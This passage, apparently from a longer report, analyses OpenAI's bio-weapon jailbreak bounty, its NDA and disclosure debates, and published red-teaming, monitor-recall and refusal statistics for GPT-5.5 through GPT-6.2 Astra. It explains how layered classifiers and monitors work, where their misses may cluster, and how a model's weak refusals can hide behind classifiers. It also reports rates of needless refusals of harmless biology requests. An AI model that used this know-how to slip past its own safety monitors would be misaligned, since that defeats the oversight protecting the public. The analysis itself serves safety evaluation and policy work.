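The NDA covers all prompts, completions, findings and communications. That seems to mean the text an entrant typed, the model's answers, whatever the entrant concluded from them, and anything OpenAI said in reply. The public terms include no expiry date for the NDA and no exception for unpaid entrants.

Secrecy is easiest to defend for the model's completions. An answer that gives real help in making a weapon is an information hazard. It can cause harm simply by spreading, and a software update can't withdraw it. Even committed advocates of open research have little reason to want it published.

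A universal jailbreak prompt is dangerous because anyone can paste it in. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), a paper on how organizations test AI systems, points out that failures may carry over from one model to another. A jailbreak written for GPT-5.5 might therefore still work on another company's model after OpenAI patches its own.

The case for confidentiality is weaker for findings and communications. Under the published terms, an entrant may not say "I worked for 60 hours and cleared two questions" or "I reported a full jailbreak in May and OpenAI fixed it in June". The first statement would give an attacker almost no help, and neither would the second once the fix works. The rule also covers failed attempts, and if nobody won, failures by skilled people are the results outsiders would most like to hear about.

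A broad agreement guards against entrants misjudging what is safe to share, since another expert might be able to rebuild a technique from a harmless-looking description. It also avoids arguments over each sentence. But OpenAI could keep that protection and still let entrants publish statements from a fixed list, such as how many hours they worked, how many questions they cleared and whether OpenAI paid them.

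### The argument for independent disclosure

In ordinary software security, a researcher usually reports a flaw privately, gives the company time to fix it and then publishes. Longpre and colleagues give 90 days as the usual period. The deadline pressures companies that would otherwise be slow to act. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for a system to report AI flaws, cites research from other industries in which disclosure by outsiders improved security and greatly sped up patching.

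Under a 90-day rule, even an entrant who reported a jailbreak on the last day of testing could have published it by October 25, 2026. The NDA removes that deadline, so an entrant who thought OpenAI was responding too slowly could not pressure it by threatening to publish.

Copying the 90-day rule for biological jailbreaks would be a mistake. The rule works for software because a published attack no longer works on updated systems, but a patched jailbreak may still work with a few changes. Longpre and colleagues do not demand publication in such cases either. Their proposal lets researchers keep details confidential when releasing them would break the law, and they expect disclosure policies to set stricter conditions for the most dangerous exploits.

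A coordination center would avoid part of this problem. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends standard report forms and a body that sends each report to the companies and agencies it concerns. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) also proposed such a center. Every company whose model is affected by a biological jailbreak could then learn of it without the jailbreak becoming public. OpenAI's NDA, read literally, would prevent entrants from sending reports to the center, so OpenAI would have to send them or grant permission.

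### Legal protection outside the program

OpenAI's bounty protects, at most, the people it selects. Others who test the same safeguards risk losing their accounts and, in principle, being sued. Longpre and colleagues reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers doing work in the public interest. Longpre's team withheld most details to protect the researchers, and also described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

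Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises, together called a safe harbor. Under the legal promise, a company would not sue good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure rules, including under US laws on computer access and on getting around copy protection. Under the technical promise, it would not penalize those researchers' accounts, and would offer an appeal and reinstatement to any researcher penalized by mistake. Neither promise would protect anyone from criminal prosecution. Longpre and colleagues insist that the company must not be the only judge of good faith.

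In response to an early draft of a paper by Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI extended its legal safe harbor to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. Longpre and colleagues welcomed the change but found its scope unclear.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, supports similar protections, but only for people who disclose flaws responsibly and do not take or misuse sensitive information. Without waiting for a law, companies could publish testing permissions and promise not to retaliate against people who report flaws.

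These proposals would protect people based on how they behave, whereas OpenAI's bounty does so based on who they are. In most areas, judging behavior is fairer and lets more talented people take part. If someone breaks the rules while testing a model for political bias, the company can withdraw protection afterwards with little harm done, but with biological weapons that may be too late. A malicious user could also claim to be a researcher, and the technical promise would then make OpenAI slower to ban them.

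Longpre and colleagues answer that malicious use stays illegal and that a company can require independent review before granting access. For biological safeguards, the second option seems much better. A legal promise covering people who find a biological jailbreak by accident and report it promptly would carry less risk, because it would not have to exempt their accounts from monitoring.

### Figures that would not reveal a method

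OpenAI could publish a good deal about the contest without describing any prompts. It did this for its own red-teaming of GPT-5, when it gave the number of experts, hours and reports. Similarly, no one can learn how to attack ChatGPT from the count of 409 rewarded vulnerabilities.

| Figure | Use to outsiders | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants, hours and attempts | Shows how hard people tried | Almost none |
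| Number of full and partial wins | Shows whether the safeguards failed | Suggests whether a search is worthwhile |
| Dates of the first full win and its fix | Shows how long the search and the repair took | Little, if the fix also stops variations |
| Success rate on each question | Shows where the safeguards are weak | Shows the same thing |

The last row should stay private, at least if it identifies the topics. Publishing the number of wins carries some risk, since news of a success could encourage others to look for the same weakness. Waiting until OpenAI has fixed the weakness and tested variations would remove most of that risk. An attacker would also not learn much from hearing that someone had found a universal jailbreak, because OpenAI has said it expects some to exist for any model.

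A company could still publish only the flattering numbers. For example, it could announce 5,000 failed attempts without saying that most came from people who gave up after an hour. To prevent this, OpenAI could list the figures it will publish before a contest opens and commit to publishing them whatever the outcome. An outside auditor bound by the same NDA could then check those figures against the logs, review the questions and grading, and publish a verdict without revealing the confidential material.

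## July to December 2026: a standing program, a $50,000 reward and what has been reported

On July 9, 2026, with 18 days of testing left in the GPT-5.5 bounty, OpenAI announced that it was turning the contest into an ongoing private program, the OpenAI Bio Bounty Program. It doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. The new amount applied to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, a family of three models whose system card OpenAI published the same day. In the announcement, OpenAI named no winner from the first ten weeks of testing, reported no partial awards and gave no count of entrants or attempts.

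### The terms of the standing program

Entrants still have to find a universal jailbreak that defeats a "predefined biosafety challenge". GPT-5.5 stayed in scope until July 27, as OpenAI had promised in April, after which only GPT-5.6 counted. Applications no longer have a deadline, and people who had applied for the GPT-5.5 bounty did not need to apply again. Everyone OpenAI accepts must have a ChatGPT account and sign an NDA. OpenAI still has discretion over awards for partial wins.

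The July announcement has fewer rules than the April application page. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI does not state the number of questions, which product entrants must attack, whether the prompt has to work from a clean chat, or whether only the first winner gets paid. Paying only the first winner makes some sense in a contest with an end date, but in a standing program it would leave entrants with no reward to work for between the first win and the next model.

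The higher reward suggests that nobody had won the first contest's main prize by July 9. Under the April rules, only the first full win earned that prize, so an earlier win would have left no main prize to raise for GPT-5.5. OpenAI may instead have decided to pay more than one winner, but that seems less likely. This inference rests on the wording of one announcement and doesn't cover the last 18 days of testing.

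A standing program gives OpenAI a pool of vetted people who can start testing a new model as soon as it comes out. In April, the company was still admitting entrants while others were already testing. But OpenAI now releases models so quickly that testers have little time with each one before the next replaces it. GPT-6 Astra followed GPT-5.6 after eight weeks, and GPT-6.2 came eleven weeks after that, both shorter gaps than the 13 weeks the GPT-5.5 contest lasted.

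OpenAI intends the program to cover its frontier models "going forward". On October 29, eight weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, it still listed only GPT-5.6 as in scope on its public page. OpenAI had said it would tell the program's researchers about changes in scope, so it may have added newer models without updating the page, and outsiders can't tell which model the $50,000 applies to.

### Reading the model's internal activity

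GPT-5.6 was a different target from GPT-5.5 because OpenAI had added a new kind of safeguard, the activation classifier. A language model calculates many intermediate numbers, called activations, to produce each word. An activation classifier looks for patterns in these numbers that suggest the model may be about to write something harmful.

OpenAI says the classifier runs while the model is writing. If it detects a worrying pattern, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The system then blocks the answer if it is harmful and resumes sending it if not. The patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune the classifiers separately for each one.

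The pause probably lets OpenAI make the classifier quite sensitive, because a false alarm causes a short delay for the user rather than a refusal. An attacker can also choose every word of a prompt but can control the model's activations only indirectly. A program that reads the activations could therefore plausibly catch some prompts that mislead one that reads the text, though OpenAI has not published a comparison.

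OpenAI uses the new system for higher-risk cases, and only on the two larger models, Sol and Terra. On those models, activation classifiers also run alongside the older topic classifier in the first tier of the ordinary monitor, and a flag from either sends the conversation to the safety reasoner. Luna, the smallest model, has only an updated topic classifier.

It is also unclear how much the change helps with biology. In the system card, OpenAI describes one monitor design for both biology and cybersecurity. But when it looked back on GPT-5.6 in September, OpenAI said it had added activation classifiers "to detect cyberabuse" and did not mention biology. The safety reasoner still makes the final judgment, and OpenAI found its performance comparable to GPT-5.5's. Activation classifiers can send more of the dangerous answers to the reasoner for review, but they can't correct its mistakes.

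### Fewer needless refusals, slightly weaker refusal training

In OpenAI's tests without the monitor, GPT-5.6 was slightly less safe than GPT-5.5, so the monitor had more to catch. The test prompts came from red-teaming, real use and synthetic data, and OpenAI had kept them out of training.

| Model | Safe responses to severe requests | Safe responses to dual-use requests | Harmless requests not refused |
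|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.0% | 91.1% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.6% | 92.6% | 98.9% |

Sol gave unsafe responses to 5.7% of the severe requests, up from 4.2% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls this a slight regression. It does not publish the number of prompts, so readers cannot tell whether some of the difference is due to chance.

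GPT-5.4 refused about 30% of the harmless requests, which involved advanced but low-risk biology. GPT-5.5 refused about 8%, and Sol about 1%. Over two releases, OpenAI made the model itself slightly less cautious and far more useful to people doing legitimate research. That is a reasonable trade if the monitor reliably catches anything harmful the model lets through.

OpenAI trains the model separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same prompts. If they failed independently, about 0.3% of severe requests would get past both (5.7% × 5.2%, using the monitor's miss rate below), but the real share is probably higher.

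### The monitor's recall

On a set of deliberately difficult biology examples, GPT-5.6's monitor flagged 94.8% of the high-risk material. Its recall was 87.7% on users' prompts and 89.7% on the model's answers.

These three figures suggest that a conversation that gets past the check on prompts is more likely to get past the check on answers too. OpenAI does not explain how it combined them, but the overall figure probably counts anything flagged by at least one check. If so, both checks missed 5.2% of cases, about four times the 1.3% expected if their mistakes were unrelated (12.3% × 10.3%). The check on answers would then have caught only about 58% of the cases that the check on prompts missed, compared with its usual 89.7%.

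OpenAI also tested the safeguards against threats that would matter for a model rated Critical. With advice from outside experts, it wrote four scenarios about novel biological threats and has shown them only to selected outside organizations. It then developed six new test tasks and had red-teamers attempt them. The safeguards caught 93.5% of their key prompts, a result OpenAI describes as early.

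The company does not give the number of prompts here either. If the figure came from 29 of 31 prompts, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 79% and 99%.

### What recall leaves unmeasured

OpenAI published its monitor's precision for GPT-5 but gives only recall for GPT-5.6, and recall does not show how much harmless material a monitor blocks. The low rate of needless refusals in the table doesn't show this either, because it describes the model without the monitor. The monitor deliberately blocks some dual-use help that the model would give, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus.

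Recall also depends on the examples used to measure it. OpenAI drew its examples from real traffic, conversations its investigators had identified, and synthetic data covering behavior not seen in real use. Such a set can't include misuse that nobody has noticed or imagined. Recall counts every miss equally, so the 5.2% missed could be mostly borderline cases or include some of the worst ones.

The most important gap for the bounty is that average recall does not show whether the monitor's misses have a common cause. If the monitor missed 5.2% of dangerous exchanges at random, the chance of getting five in a row past it would be about 4 in 10 million (0.052^5), and an attacker who needed weeks of help would have practically no chance. But if one kind of prompt reliably gets past the monitor, somebody who finds it can get all five answers and probably the next 20. Recall on a fixed test set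 could be 94.8% in either case. A search for universal jailbreaks is a way to find out which is true.

An outside test produced a much lower figure than OpenAI's. After GPT-5.6 Sol went to a limited group of organizations on June 26, SecureBio ran its BioTIER test with the safeguards switched on. Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones. The best models on the test refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts.

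The two results can both be right, because OpenAI measures its monitor against its own list of threats and SecureBio has its own view of what a model should refuse. BioTIER's prompts are also plain questions, so they don't test resistance to jailbreaks. Still, by SecureBio's standard, a user could get answers to about a third of the high-risk prompts without a jailbreak, though SecureBio has noted that these answers vary a good deal in risk. The bounty can't reveal this kind of weakness, because OpenAI pays entrants for getting the model to answer questions that OpenAI has decided to forbid.

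### The other searches for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6

The bounty was one of several searches for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and most of the others gave testers better access. OpenAI gave four private red-teaming firms a special connection to the model from June 3, more than a month before it published the system card. These firms could read the safety reasoner's notes and see in real time how the classifiers labeled each exchange. The UK AI Security Institute had the same information and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies.

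| Search | Special access | Effort | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four private firms | Safety reasoner's notes, live classifier labels | More than a month | OpenAI fixed all findings before launch; no separate count for biology |
| UK AI Security Institute | The same, plus exact policy wording | Several rounds | Universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round; no biology result |
| OpenAI's automated search | Not stated | Over 700,000 GPU hours | Best jailbreak cut from 10% to 0% on cybersecurity tasks; no biology result |
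| Standing program | None in the public terms | Open-ended | None |

Seeing inside the safeguards makes a tester much more productive. When a prompt fails, an ordinary user sees only a refusal or a blocked answer and has to guess why. A tester who can read the reasoner's notes knows which layer flagged the prompt or answer, and why. If testers with that access find nothing, that is stronger evidence that the safeguards work than if testers without it find nothing. But a bounty entrant attacks the product as a real attacker would, so a successful jailbreak by an entrant would demonstrate the danger more directly.

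OpenAI's automated search was also far larger than anything a few dozen people could do by hand. By the company's count, it used the equivalent of 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or 80 years on a single chip. At an assumed $1 an hour, the search would have cost 14 times the bounty's top reward.

Nearly all the published results from these searches concern cybersecurity. OpenAI tested the automated search's best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of them, compared with 83.6% for Sol without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak hardly reduced its ability. Anthropic had reported that most jailbreaks of its own systems for CBRN weapons badly degraded the answers. The CyberGym result is a reason not to assume that jailbreaks will always do so, but it is little evidence of whether a biological jailbreak of Sol would preserve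 the quality of its answers.

Cybersecurity is easier to score than biology because a computer can check whether an attack worked. In biology, someone has to grade a written answer or test it in a laboratory, which nobody should do with a dangerous answer. This may be why OpenAI's procedure for testing the private firms' jailbreaks is more extensive for cybersecurity. The jailbreaks first had to produce forbidden content on several examples, which OpenAI graded with separate rubrics for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI then ran promising attacks through long hacking tests, but it describes no equivalent second stage for biology.

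The bounty could therefore have added a published result for biology, which the larger searches lacked. But OpenAI leaves it out of the GPT-5.6 card's account of the safeguards, even though it announced the standing program the day it published the card. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI had cited its bug bounty as one reason the remaining risk was acceptable, but for GPT-5.6 it refers only to continued testing by outsiders and a rapid response team.

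OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August and kept the same safeguards. Entrants who had been working on the July model may still have had to adapt, because a change to the model can stop a jailbreak from working even when the software around the model stays the same.

### GPT-6 Astra's stronger refusals

In September, OpenAI reversed the decline in how safely its models themselves responded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports safe responses to 99.8% of severe biology requests and 97.0% of dual-use ones. Unsafe responses to severe requests fell to 0.2%, from 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Needless refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.1% to 2.2%, still below GPT-5.5's 8.3%.

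OpenAI also gave Astra a second, stricter boundary for high-risk situations. When OpenAI switches it on, the model withholds detail on a wider range of dual-use topics. Signs of misuse on an account can now change how the model responds, which connects two layers that had worked separately. A persistent attacker could face a more cautious model before losing the account.

SecureBio's test points in the same direction. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the BioTIER prompts that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. But it also answered fewer of the harmless prompts, 95.3% compared with Sol's 99%. Astra's refusal rate was still below the 90% that SecureBio reported for the best models when it assessed Sol.

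OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks in two ways, both without the monitor. It first used a fixed set of attacks on biology, violence and cybersecurity that other AI models had written. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, to check that Astra had not just learned to recognize familiar attacks. OpenAI reports high refusal rates on this set. Earlier models did worse, but the comparison is unfair because the attacks were designed to beat earlier models.

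The other test used attackers that could read Astra's replies and adapt over many turns, which the GPT-5.5 bounty's single-prompt rule had excluded. OpenAI gave the attackers a limited number of attempts and counted a model as successful only if it resisted all of them. This is much harsher than averaging the results, because small chances of failure add up over many attempts. Astra did better than earlier models, even though its training had not included these attackers.

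Four private firms again looked for jailbreaks, and this time none found one that met OpenAI's criteria. A jailbreak had to give access to content OpenAI forbids without making the model much less capable. OpenAI's own search, which covered both cyber and biological safeguards, found new jailbreaks, and the company says it put fixes in place. The ones it describes helped with hacking, and it gives no separate result for biology. One measured part of this search used about 200,000 GPU hours, not counting computation by the attacking models, so the figure isn't comparable with the 700,000 for GPT-5.6.

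As with GPT-5.6, OpenAI's account of Astra's safeguards does not mention the bounty.

### A weakness behind GPT-6.2's filters

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 and again rated it High in biology, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Before launch, SecureBio tested several versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards, so it could see what each layer of safeguards contributed.

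One of its tests measures whether a model will help someone get around the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a surprising result with the biological classifiers switched off.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| Early version, classifiers off | 2.1% |
| Updated version, classifiers off | 100% |
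| Three versions with production safeguards | 100% |
| Version with no biological safeguards | 0% |

The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused almost none of the requests on this test, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them even with their classifiers off. It sometimes replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and kept helping, and SecureBio warned that such help could also apply to harmful material.

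SecureBio received access on October 26 and four days later sent OpenAI preliminary findings that showed a serious weakness. OpenAI addressed it before launch, supplying updated versions on November 6. The version with its classifiers off refused every request on the test, though a perfect score on a second run does not rule out weak refusals on similar requests.

Ordinary users would have been blocked throughout, because the versions with production safeguards never let a request through. Those safeguards also made the model's weakness almost impossible to see from outside. A bounty entrant attacking the full product would have had to get past the classifiers to discover that the model itself offered hardly any further resistance.

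This is a good reason to test each layer separately as well as run a bounty on the whole system. SecureBio points out that someone might jailbreak the classifiers, and that OpenAI can switch them off for trusted users. In either case, the model's own refusals would be the main remaining protection within the conversation. The risk is greater when a new model replaces one with strong refusals, since people may assume the new model's refusals are just as strong.

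The version with no biological safeguards also indicates what a perfect jailbreak could give an attacker. It scored 69.8% on the DNA-screening test, so the refusals were blocking a real ability. Such a version did less well when OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to look for ideas for new threats with it. They wrote short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker with no specialist knowledge might. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes their verdict that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". An expert attacker would presumably ask better questions, so the result is more reassuring about novices than about specialists.

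### No public result from the bounty

No award from the GPT-5.5 bounty or the standing program was publicly known by early December 2026, more than four months after testing on GPT-5.5 ended. OpenAI reported no finding or fix from the contest in its July announcement, and did not credit the contest with anything in its accounts of the safeguards on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

The bounty may still have influenced later models. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added training data to strengthen refusals where previous models had been weak, and it tested the result with prompts from red-teaming. Some of those prompts could have come from bounty entrants, but OpenAI does not say so, and the NDA stops the entrants from disclosing it.

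OpenAI has disclosed some unflattering results, including that the UK AI Security Institute broke GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round. This may be only weak evidence that it would also have disclosed a successful biological jailbreak. The institute is a government body that publishes its own research, so OpenAI could not count on that result staying private, whereas it controls what anyone may publish about the bounty.

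How much can be inferred from OpenAI's silence depends on how likely it was to announce each result. Suppose someone thought there was a 30% chance of a full win on GPT-5.5. If OpenAI would have announced a win half the time and never announced a contest without a winner, its silence should lower that estimate to about 18%. But a contest that nobody won is good publicity, so the company had a reason to announce that too. If it was equally likely to announce either result, the estimate should stay at 30%.
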